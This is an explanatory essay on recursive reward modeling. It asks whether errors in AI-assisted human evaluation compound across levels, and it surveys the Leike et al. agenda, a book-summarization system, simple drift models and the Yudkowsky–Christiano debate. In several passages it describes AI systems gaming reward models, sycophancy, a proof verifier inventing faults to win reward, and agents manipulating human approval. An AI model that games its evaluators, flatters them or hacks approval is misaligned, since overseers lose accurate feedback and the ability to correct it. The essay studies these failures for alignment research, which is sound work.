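# Does recursive reward modeling keep its target? How errors carry from one level of AI-assisted evaluation to the next

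## How recursive reward modeling works and what it means for its target to drift

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed way of training AI systems to do work that people cannot judge without help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the method. AI systems with easier jobs can help a person judge AI systems with harder ones. The next system is trained on the person's judgments, including any way the help has changed them. The 2018 agenda left open whether the person's original aim survives many rounds of this.

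### The procedure

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent toward behavior that earns more of it. An Atari game's score can serve as the reward, but tasks like answering email or running a business don't come with a score. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose reward modeling, which learns the reward from the user. The user looks at what the agent did and gives feedback, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. The two train at the same time, and the user needs to give feedback on only some of what the agent does. The user also doesn't need to know how to do the task. For example, someone who can recognize a won game of Go can let the learning algorithm work out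 which moves led to the win.

Reward modeling assumes that the user can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Leike and colleagues list cases where this assumption fails: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, the internal activations of a neural network, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, which has delayed effects.

The recursion addresses those cases. The user first trains an agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge without help. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of A₂. The user's verdicts train a reward model, and A₂ trains on the reward model's scores. A₂ then helps the user judge the work of A₃, and so on, with agent *k* learning from judgments that the user made with the help of agent *k* − 1. (Some later accounts, such as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), start the count at A₀.) The help can be background information,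 a summary of a large body of data, an interpretation of the new agent's internals, or the answer to a sub-question that the user split off. An agent in this role is called an evaluation assistant, and the user's verdict given with its help is called an assisted judgment.

Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge its work unaided, the user would have to read each novel in full. So an assistant extracts the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarizes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks, none of which involves writing a novel. Because the assistant learns to help with judging and the writing agent learns to write, the writing agent never copies the assistant. It receives the user's verdict, which is influenced by what the assistant showed the user. Leike and colleagues say that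 in practice the agents might train jointly and share parameters. That would let the assistant affect the writing agent more directly.

The proposal depends on two assumptions. Leike and colleagues first assume that a model can learn a user's intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy. They reason that most people can read other people's intentions, and that machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior, as refereeing a research paper is easier than writing a brilliant one. They concede that this isn't true of a yes-or-no question when the user has only the answer to inspect, but evaluation becomes easier than answering if the user also asks for an explanation.

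"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" supports its second assumption, that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior for many tasks, with an analogy to complexity theory. Checking that a round trip through a graph visits every vertex exactly once is quick, whereas finding such a trip can take exponential time with known algorithms. In logical notation, the agent looks for some *x* that passes a test, ∃*x* φ(*x*), and the user applies the test φ. With an assistant, this becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*). A₂ proposes a plan *x*, A₁ replies with some *y*, such as the worst weakness it can find, and the plan passes if it survives every such reply. Each further level adds a quantifier, and a finite number of them can express basically every formal statement that mathematicians care about. The analogy is encouraging about how far the method could reach, but it doesn't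 address drift, because it keeps φ the same at every depth, and a human verdict may change from level to level when it rests on an assistant's advice.

As *k* rises, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation work. Leike and colleagues expect the user's contribution to become more abstract or coarse-grained, with automated systems filling in the details once the user trusts them to. How the user divides up the work then matters a great deal, because if nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, the next agent may push that aspect in any direction. In the 2018 procedure, the user's feedback trains every agent; *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) incorrectly describes recursive reward modeling as removing humans from the loop after the first iteration. The human judge at each level has a regular chance to notice that something has gone wrong, but an assistant's errors also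 enter the process through that judge.

Leike and colleagues class recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described in the same year. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes iterated amplification as alternating between two steps. In amplification, an agent solves a task by breaking it into subtasks that it can already handle. In distillation, a new agent trains on those solutions and becomes the starting point for the next round. Recursive reward modeling keeps this alternation but trains the new agent to search for behavior that the assisted user will score highly, whereas the imitation-based version trains it to copy the amplified agent's answers. The search can find better work than the user could have produced, but it can also find behavior that the user wrongly scores highly, so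 errors in judgment may well do more harm here than under imitation.

Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate. Mistakes by the narrower agent A*ₖ*₋₁ might lead to larger mistakes in the training of A*ₖ*, or the process might correct itself so that small mistakes shrink. They mention ensembles of agents, and agents that look for mistakes and counteract them, as possible ways to achieve this. They argue that if error accumulation is bounded and reward modeling yields aligned agents, one could make a case, similar to a proof by induction, that the whole hierarchy is aligned. The base case is A₁, which the user evaluated without help, and the inductive step goes from *k* − 1 to *k*. That step must preserve the property being proved, but an agent that is "aligned apart from a small error" may help train one with a larger error. The course provider BlueDot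 Impact gives the example of an evaluator prone to flattery that helps train a worse agent at the next level. Even if the error is bounded, the bound may be larger than the user would accept.

### What counts as drift

It is better to measure errors against the user's reflective intent, meaning what the original user would endorse with adequate information and time to think, if there is a determinate answer, than against the user's immediate judgment, which the assistance is meant to improve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a similar goal for AI-assisted oversight, which is to produce a signal as good as a human overseer could give who understood all the reasons behind an AI system's output and could reflect on the decision without limit. Nobody can observe such a judgment, so experimenters choose tasks where they know the right answer by other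 means. Such tasks are easier to find in arithmetic than in writing fantasy novels.

Target drift happens when what the assisted judgments reward moves away from the user's reflective intent across levels. To extend the novel-writing example downward, suppose that A₁ summarizes single chapters, A₂ summarizes whole novels and A₃ writes them. The user, reading chapters unaided, slightly prefers summaries that wrap events up neatly, so A₁ learns to write that way. The user then checks A₂'s summaries of whole novels against A₁'s chapter summaries, which already omit the loose ends. When the user judges A₃'s novels, an ambiguous novel gets a thin summary and a tidy one gets a full summary, so the user rates the tidy one higher. A₃ can therefore learn to write tidy novels even if each judgment looked right to the user who made it. After reading a few of these novels in full, the user might have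 preferred ambiguous ones.

Drift is a change in how the user judges the same work from one level to the next. If the user underrates slow openings by the same amount at every level, the judgments are mistaken but have not drifted. To detect drift, the user would have to judge a single set of novels with help from each successive assistant, to see how the verdicts change. Comparing what A₁, A₂ and A₃ do would not reveal drift, since they do different jobs.

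If the user and the training method are held constant, one round of the recursion works like a function *T* that takes the standard of judgment at one level, *J*, and returns the standard at the next, *T*(*J*). A fixed point is a standard that another round would leave unchanged, *T*(*J*) = *J*. Reflective intent may or may not be a fixed point. Repeated rounds could converge near reflective intent, converge on some other standard (such as a preference for tidy plots), move further from reflective intent each time, or never settle. There are arguments for each outcome.

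Random labeling noise differs from drift because errors in both directions tend to cancel out. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online participants rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict on each sentence, based on five or six ratings on average, matched 80.6% of the time. More raters might have removed some of the remaining error. But adding raters doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share, and only a shared mistake pushes the next agent in a consistent direction.

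An agent can also exploit a flaw in its reward model without any change in the user's standard. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Anyone watching would have rated the play poorly, but their ratings could not change the frozen reward model. The obvious fix is fresh feedback from the same user. Fresh feedback does much less against drift, because the user, still helped by the same assistant, approves of what the agent is doing. Exploitation can lead to drift, though, if an agent that has learned to game its reward model becomes the next evaluation assistant.

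A user's criteria can also change because the user has learned something. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of developers who graded language-model outputs with an AI tool, found that they kept revising their criteria as they graded, a pattern it calls criteria drift. This counts as target drift only if it leads away from the user's reflective intent, and a grader who now spots a real fault has moved toward it. Learning and target drift can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions how far its own participants' criteria had changed and how far they were responding to the particular outputs in front of them. The distinction is harder to make in a recursion, because the assistant selects much of what the user sees.

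### Published systems

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest published case of several levels with human judges at each. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books that averaged over 100,000 words, most of them fiction. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. Human labelers wrote summaries of passages and compared pairs of machine-written ones. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and the summarizer trained on its scores. The passage summaries were then joined to form the text for the next level, where labelers repeated the process, and so on up to a summary of the whole book. The labelers never had to read the book, and collecting the data without the recursion would have cost over fifty times more per item.

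Wu and colleagues say their approach can count as a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are seen as helping the human judge the higher-level ones. It is a simple form, because one model did every job in the tree and every job was summarizing, so the assistant's task was almost the same as that of the agent being judged. Labelers also judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it. A summary that faithfully compressed a mistaken one could therefore get the top rating, and the labeler at that level had no way to see the inherited mistake.

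By 2025, AI systems regularly helped judge and train other AI systems, often with people involved at the start and fewer later. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using the model itself to assist in fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the laboratory DeepSeek, gives a much fuller account. Mathematical experts scored proofs, and a verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier could earn full reward for a correct score even if it invented the faults, so experts scored its analyses too, and a second model trained on those scores was used to discourage such inventions. The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model, and its analyses helped human annotators label new proofs for training the verifier further. That comes close to the 2018 recursion, except that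 in the last two rounds automatic labels replaced the annotators entirely (Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment). *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a recommender system, likewise describes a cycle that runs autonomously after initial human annotation. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which a single model splits up a task, solves the parts and evaluates them, with verified outcomes as the anchor. In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind still listed recursive reward modeling among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. The book summarizer is a partial exception, but no later published system has come to light that runs several levels with a human judging at each.

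## The case that small distortions compound

A user whose judgment shifts a little with each assistant's help could end up, after enough levels, rewarding work that they never wanted. Nobody has to make a large mistake for this to happen, and no agent has to act against the user. The argument has four premises:

1. An evaluation assistant's help changes the user's judgments, and some of the change leads away from the user's reflective intent.
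2. The next agent trains on those judgments and learns to satisfy the distorted standard.
3. That agent becomes the next evaluation assistant, and its help carries the distortion into the judgments at the next level.
4. Nothing outside the loop removes the inherited distortion.

If all four hold, each level starts with the previous level's distortion and adds its own.

Sycophancy is a simple example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a language model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward modeling applied to language models.) Suppose a user rates an assistant slightly higher when it shares their first impression. The assistant learns to agree a little too often. When the user then reviews research plans with its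 help, the assistant lists fewer flaws in plans that look sound at first glance and confirms the user's impression, so the plan-writing agent learns to write plans that look sound at first glance. Once that agent becomes an evaluation assistant, it writes reports that look sound at first glance too. BlueDot Impact notes that ordinary training on human feedback already produces sycophancy, and that it isn't clear recursion would solve the problem.

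The user may also get tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this could feed back into training. An alert overseer may scrutinize an agent's plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may approve it quickly because the rationale reads fluently. If developers treat both approvals as signs of success, training favors confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny further, even if no developer intends this. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and focuses on deployed agents, so it makes the first two premises plausible but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in a recursion.

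The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the user is the obvious reason to doubt that premise. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of iterated amplification, notes that a human takes part in every round and, unlike the agents, isn't a product of the previous one. But people can only correct the errors they notice, and at higher levels those are mostly the ones an assistant points out.

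When Vika (2018) announced Leike and colleagues' proposal on the forum LessWrong, in *New safety research agenda*, the commenter Wei Dai raised a related worry. He wrote that people's judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations and could fail if an AI system quickly moved them far outside it. Leike replied that the human must at least realize when their judgment is unreliable, and then ask for more help or defer to some other process. He called the problem important but outside the agenda's scope. In recursive reward modeling, though, the extra help is likely to come from the same line of assistants.

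Real-world outcomes could also correct the loop. If readers dislike the novels, the developers can find out why. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about using AI agents to do safety research, argues that this correction may come too late when the stakes are high, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone catches the error.

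People who hold rival views reject different parts of the argument. Those who expect the recursion to correct its own errors deny premise 4. They think the user judges every level by a standard that no assistant supplied, and better assistants help the user apply it, so most of the inherited distortion disappears. Those who expect the recursion to settle on a different target deny premise 4 only in part. They think something stops the distortion from growing but doesn't bring the judgments back to the user's reflective intent. Those who think there is no stable target reject premise 1's assumption that the user has a fixed reflective intent from which to measure distortion. They think the user may have no such intent, or that it may change as the assistants shape the user's views.

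### How fast the distortion grows

Let *d*(*k*) be the distortion in the judgments that train agent *k*. The simplest model of the argument is

*d*(*k*) = *b* + λ·*d*(*k* − 1), with *d*(0) = 0.

The fresh error *b* is the distortion that a level adds by itself. The gain λ is the fraction of the previous level's distortion that reappears. The first level has distortion *b*, the second *b* + λ*b*, the third *b* + λ*b* + λ²*b*, and so on. The sum of this series is

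*d*(*k*) = *b*(1 − λ*ᵏ*)/(1 − λ)

when λ isn't 1. When λ is exactly 1, nothing fades and nothing grows, so the distortion is just *kb*. Premise 4, read strictly, means that λ is at least 1.

Suppose the user rates novels from 0 to 1 and *d* is the undeserved bonus a tidy plot receives. Each level adds a fresh error of 0.02. The table shows the bonus after ten levels, and the typical size of the error if each level's fresh error is instead random, with a typical size of 0.02 and no preferred direction. All of these numbers are hypothetical.

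| Gain (λ) | Bonus after 10 levels | Where the bonus settles | Typical random error after 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | keeps growing | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | keeps growing | 0.18 |

With a gain of 1.2, an ambiguous novel would have to be better than a tidy one by more than half the scale to outscore it. At the fourteenth level, the bonus for tidiness would exceed the whole scale, which is impossible, so the linear model must break down before then.

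A gain λ below one stops the distortion from growing indefinitely but doesn't remove it. If each level adds a fresh error *b*, the distortion settles where *d* = *b* + λ*d*, which gives *d* = *b*/(1 − λ). A process that removes a tenth of the inherited distortion at each level therefore settles at ten times the fresh error. Whether a "self-correcting" recursion keeps the distortion small depends on how strongly it corrects.

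Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel. One level might favor tidy plots and the next ambiguous ones. If the errors are independent and average zero, their squares add up. Ten levels with errors of 0.02 and a gain of 1 then give a typical total error of 0.02 × √10, or about 0.06, compared with 0.20 if all the errors point the same way. These are errors of a whole level, not the mistakes of single raters. Cancellation protects much less when the gain is above 1, because an early random error then grows at every later level.

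The model keeps the fresh error *b* constant, which may be too optimistic. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano's contest for evidence that his approach to AI safety would fail, the entrant eric_langlois argued that the loss of alignment isn't zero and increases with the gain in capability. He reasoned that amplification easily turns into a search for outcomes that the human rates highly, which goes wrong wherever the human misjudges an outcome. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) also starts from the premise that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. If *b* starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.02 per level, the distortion after ten levels at a gain of 0.5 is 0.36 instead of 0.04, and it keeps rising.

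Each aspect of a judgment has its own gain. Assistants that look up facts might reduce factual errors at every level while a preference for tidy plots grows. If the gain for one aspect is above one, the error in that aspect keeps growing from level to level, even if the average gain over all aspects is well below one.

### Where the proof by induction fails

The inductive argument that Leike and colleagues suggested needs a property that each agent passes on intact. In a comment under Vika's post, Christiano said his version would require amplification to preserve alignment "or some similar invariant". Distillation would have to preserve it too, as long as the expert doing the training is smart enough relative to the agent being trained, and amplification would have to produce experts that are smart enough. He expected either amplification or distillation to contain almost all of the difficulty.

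Perfect alignment would serve as the invariant if any agent had it. In practice the property has to be approximate: agent *k*'s standard lies within some tolerance ε of the user's reflective intent. The base case is that A₁ lies within ε. The inductive step then has to show that if agent *k* − 1 lies within ε, so does agent *k*, with the same ε. In the linear model, a level that inherits a distortion of ε ends up with *b* + λε. The step therefore works only if

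*b* + λε ≤ ε,

which requires λ below 1 and ε of at least *b*/(1 − λ). With a fresh error of 0.02 and a gain of 0.5, the user has to tolerate a distortion of 0.04. With a gain of 0.9, the user has to tolerate 0.20. With a gain of 1 or more, no tolerance works.

A chain of steps of the form "if one agent is nearly aligned, the next will be nearly aligned" proves nothing about the last agent if the second "nearly" is wider than the first. Each step may still sound true, just as removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, though removing enough of them does. Suppose a developer compares each agent's standard only with its predecessor's. At a gain of 1, the developer finds a harmless difference of 0.02 in every comparison, but after fifty levels the bonus for a tidy plot covers the whole scale. To catch this drift, the developer would have to compare later agents with the original user's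 considered judgment, which becomes hard to obtain.

Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists obstacles that might "totally kill" his approach, including kinds of errors that amplification makes larger and that nobody can easily control.

A small average error can also hide a large error on some tasks. Another commenter on the prize argued that a powerful AI's alignment depends on what it decides in extreme situations, which are hard to test, and saw no reason why even the first round of training would preserve alignment there. Christiano answered that an agent will naturally do worse in unusual situations, and that his main concern was whether it would remain corrigible, which roughly means that it keeps accepting correction. If the commenter is right, the induction has no base case. A₁ could be within 0.02 of the user's intent on every task the user has tried and far from it on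 tasks that only A₅ will face.

### What no assistant checks

A single level can also add a large error if the user doesn't assess some aspect of the work. The next agent may then push that aspect in a consistent direction rather than at random. Suppose the assistant reports on a novel's plot, grammar, characters and flow, but nobody checks whether passages come from existing books. Copying polished passages improves the flow without making the other three worse. Training therefore rewards copying, and the agent may end up writing novels with hardly any original prose.

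The user left only one item off a list, but the resulting error can be large because an agent can give up as much of an unscored quality as it takes to raise the scored ones. If the unscored quality has no bearing on the scores, training may leave it roughly where it was. The omission is dangerous when neglecting that quality raises the scores.

The gap can then pass to the next level. Suppose the copying agent helps the user judge an agent that plans and edits whole series of novels, and the user asks it what else to look at. Nothing in the copying agent's training rewarded it for mentioning originality, so its list may leave originality out too.

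Leike and colleagues hope to use the recursion against this problem. A₂ would propose a way to divide up the evaluation, and A₁ would name aspects that the proposal leaves out. This should catch omissions that A₁ can recognize, but A₁ learned what counts as an omission from the same user. Leike and colleagues also mention judging the proposed division by its real-world results. That check takes longer, but it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of originality beforehand, since a publisher's lawyers would bring it up.

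Having several assistants doesn't necessarily help either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that individually correct results can still mislead when combined if people misjudge how correlated the results' uncertainties are. Suppose five assistants each miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If they miss it independently, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all learned from the same distorted judgments and miss the same cases, all five will miss it once in ten. A user who sees five clean reports can't tell from them whether the assistants' errors are independent.

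Lang and Forré propose correcting for what the user didn't know. Their method models the evaluator's beliefs about the AI system's behavior and interprets the feedback in light of them. If a user gave a novel full marks while believing the prose to be original, the marks are evidence that the user values original prose, and the training process shouldn't count them in favor of copied prose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly suggests modeling how human oversight deviates from the ideal and accounting for the deviations automatically. Either would be an exception to premise 4 if it worked, because the correction wouldn't depend on the user noticing the error during the evaluation. But someone has to know, or estimate well, what the user believed, which is easier for a mistake that people have studied than for an aspect of the work that never occurred to anybody.

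### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

The most detailed early dispute about whether alignment survives such a recursion is between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published his *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* with Christiano's replies inserted in the text. Yudkowsky was criticizing amplification by imitation, not recursive reward modeling, and he warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal. Some of his objections apply fully to recursive reward modeling, while others hardly apply.

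One of them bears directly on premise 4. Christiano had used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and then searches again with the better network. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo stays on target because the rules of Go determine who won. He asked readers to imagine a different Go network, whose play gets somewhat better if it runs for longer, up to a point. Each successor is trained only to reach the same internal state sooner. Nothing outside the network scores a game, so once running for longer stops helping, its successors keep whatever evaluations it has reached. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't find this a strong objection, because he thinks people will eventually converge on good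 enough answers.

This objection also applies to recursive reward modeling, though there a person scores the work at every level. Whether that person can provide an independent check, as the rules of Go do, depends on how much the assistants influence the scores. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested an experiment with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. A fixed calculation normally judges its games from the whole board, without input from the player. The experiment would make the judge depend on the player's help and test whether training becomes unstable.

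Yudkowsky also argued that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, he argued, good people who each operate a piece of a huge computation can't direct it toward good ends if none of them understands what it is doing. He imagined agents that live for one day, know arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He couldn't see how a long sequence of them would invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless they were blindly running some larger program, and their good intentions wouldn't carry over to that program.

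Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, and that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He wanted to build weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimization, and repeat. When a commenter objected that there is obviously pressure toward misalignment, Christiano answered that he aimed to remove it and did not claim to have done so. He listed several sources of pressure that still worried him, including selection among ideas as they spread from person to person.

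eric_langlois won $3,000 in the contest for a more technical version of Yudkowsky's objection. Christiano hoped to protect each small agent from manipulation by showing it very little information. eric_langlois argued that a system of such agents could probably still run any program, so the right input could make the whole system produce arbitrary output without corrupting any single agent. Limiting what each agent sees might even make such inputs harder to detect.

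Recursive reward modeling partly avoids the problem of parts and wholes. As Leike explained under Vika's post, it divides up only the evaluation of the task and leaves the task itself whole. The novelist agent is a single trained system that can learn skills no assistant has by trial and error, so the puzzle about one-day agents inventing advanced mathematics mostly disappears. But the evaluation still has parts. If one assistant reports on the plot, another on the prose and a third on the facts, the user, much like the person in Searle's room, may accept three accurate reports without understanding how the novel works as a whole.

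Yudkowsky's next worry was inexact copying. Imitation attracted him because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But he thought perfect imitation was harder than superhuman performance. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go just like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one that beats him. So the copies will be imperfect, and he didn't know how fast the guarantee of trustworthiness weakens as they get worse. He thought it depended on the kind of imperfection. A copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower would probably be safe, while a copy that people merely can't tell apart from a human might have any flaw that people can't detect. The recursion then copies systems built out of imperfect copies, and Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that the results would still be good after this second round of inexact copying.

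Christiano said he had never counted on perfect imitation. Given good enough oversight and reliability, he expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place" without doing any problematic optimization, and he wanted a setup in which being much less capable doesn't break alignment. In the linear model, this roughly means that the errors would be blunders with no consistent direction. The researcher Rohin Shah, whose summary appears in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, named this as one of his two main worries about the approach. He was somewhat optimistic that good tools for interpreting a network's internals would make the oversight work, but much less optimistic if those tools weren't enough.

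The objection about inexact copies doesn't literally apply to recursive reward modeling, because the new agent isn't a copy of anyone. But Yudkowsky said that an exact copy shares its original's alignment in a way that a reinforcement learner trained to maximize a human's approval does not. Recursive reward modeling therefore lacks from the start the protection he feared imitation would lose. The question for this method is how inaccurate a reward model can be before the agent finds and exploits the inaccuracy.

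Yudkowsky called his remaining objection "X-and-only-X". Suppose X is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works by running it, but far harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. A test for X can't rule out a hidden Y, so training on the test rewards any program that passes, including one that also does Y.

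Christiano accepted the problem and proposed a two-part solution. In the first part, which he called informed oversight, a smarter agent would oversee the weaker one with some access to its internal reasoning, perhaps through shared network weights, to tell whether an action had been optimized for an undesirable Y. In the second, developers would search for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, or for evidence that it won't. He called both problems hard, and said that a convincing argument that either was impossible would largely persuade him that his approach was doomed. He also noted that the smarter overseer would have to come from amplification, which requires the induction to have worked up to that point. The defense at each level therefore depends on agents that earlier levels produced, and those agents may already have inherited a distortion.

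This objection applies fully to recursive reward modeling. Yudkowsky introduced it as a problem with standard reinforcement learning, which the method uses to train its agents. An evaluation assistant can look for a hidden Y that the user would miss, which is better than testing for X alone. But the agent being evaluated trains on the resulting verdict, so a Y that both the assistant and the user miss goes unpunished, and is rewarded if it also helps with X.

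Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the combined system became a powerful optimizer of its own members' approval. He wrote that if something much smarter than a group of ordinary people were trained to make them report high approval, he would expect it to "hack" them, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization, and said that amplification works only if it can increase capability without this. Recursive reward modeling deliberately optimizes for approval at every level, whereas in amplification by imitation such optimization is an accident to prevent. Recursive reward modeling relies on the assistants to make the user's approval hard to win by deception.

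## The case that the recursion corrects its own errors

The recursion corrects its own errors only if the gain stays below one, meaning that each level passes on less distortion than it receives. This could happen if several assistants check one another, if the user judges some of the work without an assistant, or if the assistants try to get the user's mistakes fixed.

### Independent checks

Suppose three assistants each report whether a novel copies passages from existing books, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The user goes with the majority. If the assistants err independently, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1³ = 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than one assistant alone. If they act as one judge in half of all cases and independently in the other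 half, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time, and adding more assistants that behave the same way could not bring that below 5%.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states that as independent voters are added, the majority verdict converges on the right answer, provided that each voter is right more than half the time. If each is usually wrong, voting makes a wrong verdict more likely. Three independent assistants who each misjudge a certain kind of ending 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, an undated online note, argues that for checks built on language models, independence is harder to achieve than above-chance accuracy.

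The user can also misread the vote. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in circuits with unreliable parts, where a gate takes the majority of three copies of a computation but sometimes outputs the wrong result itself. If each copy is wrong with probability *a* and the gate with probability ε, Evans and Schulman (2003) give the chance of a wrong output as

(1 − ε)(*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)) + ε((1 − *a*)³ + 3*a*(1 − *a*)²).

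When ε is one sixth or more, the output is wrong more often than its inputs for every *a* below one half, so voting can't help. Below one sixth, voting can lower the error rate, but only to a floor. If the output of each vote feeds the next, that floor is about 6% for a gate that errs one time in twenty and about 15% for a gate that errs one time in ten. Sun (2025) extends the analysis to majorities of any size and finds a similar threshold. In recursive reward modeling, the user acts as the gate at every level, so adding assistants doesn't remove the need for a user who understands their reports.

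A critic, meaning an assistant trained to find mistakes, can succeed where a vote fails. If one critic shows the user the copied page next to the original, it doesn't matter that four others missed it. If criticism leads the user to remove a share *c* of the inherited distortion at each level, the gain falls from λ to (1 − *c*)λ. At λ = 1.2, critics have to get more than a sixth of the distortion removed to bring the gain below 1. They can only help with faults that the user recognizes once they are pointed out. A critic rewarded for finding faults may also invent some, as DeepSeek's proof verifier could, and every invented fault that the user believes adds to the fresh error.

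In 2016, Christiano worked through a more ambitious form of voting called reliability amplification. Combining many agents makes the result more capable but less reliable. If a decision rests on ten contributions, any of which can ruin it, and each goes bad 1% of the time, the decision goes bad almost 10% of the time. Repeating this drives the failure rate toward one, so Christiano wanted a repair step between rounds. Three copies of an agent discuss a question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. If each copy is bad with a small probability ε, the step fails with probability of about 3ε², when two or more copies are bad. When only one is bad, the step improves on a random choice as long as the two good copies recognize good proposals at better than chance.

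In the best case, the repair step turns a failure rate of ε into about 3ε². Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten. An agent that starts at 0.1% rises to 1% and falls back to 0.03%, so it ends the round more reliable than it began. An agent that starts at 1% rises to 10% and falls back only to 2.8%. The agent becomes more reliable only if its starting rate is below about a third of a percent. Above that rate, it becomes less reliable with every round.

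Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that such a scheme would help on balance. A question put to an agent may have many right answers, while a circuit has only one. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with good answers can't recognize other good answers, the failure rate can't fall below 1%. A bad agent that is much more capable than the other two could sway the vote. The discussion also leaves each agent less time to think about the question.

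The scheme is designed for rare failures that affect one copy and not the others. Recursive reward modeling already has some protection against these because, as Christiano noted, a reinforcement learner responds to its average reward. If the overseer's judgment fails at random 1% of the time, the reward shifts by only 0.01, too little to make a terrible action attractive. Drift comes from judgments that are all slightly wrong in the same direction. A shift of 0.01 can decide between two otherwise equal novels, and if three copies of an assistant all favor the tidier one, they will approve each other's reports.

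### Judgments made without help

The user could judge some of the work at every level without an assistant. Let *u* be the distortion in those unassisted judgments. If the reward model gives them a weight of α and the assisted judgments the remaining weight, the linear model becomes

*d*(*k*) = (1 − α)(*b* + λ·*d*(*k* − 1)) + α*u*.

The gain is now (1 − α)λ, where α is the weight on the unassisted judgments. The gain falls below one when α is above one sixth if λ = 1.2, or above one half if λ = 2. The table continues the earlier example, in which *d* is the undeserved bonus for a tidy plot. It assumes a fresh error of 0.02 and λ = 1.2. All the numbers are hypothetical.

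| Weight on unassisted judgments (α) | Gain | Where the bonus settles if *u* = 0 | Where the bonus settles if *u* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | keeps growing | keeps growing |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A weight just above the threshold stops the growth but leaves a bonus of 0.40, even if the user's unassisted judgments are perfect. With a much larger weight, the assisted judgments hardly count and the result approaches what the user would have said alone, so the bonus stays small only if *u* is small.

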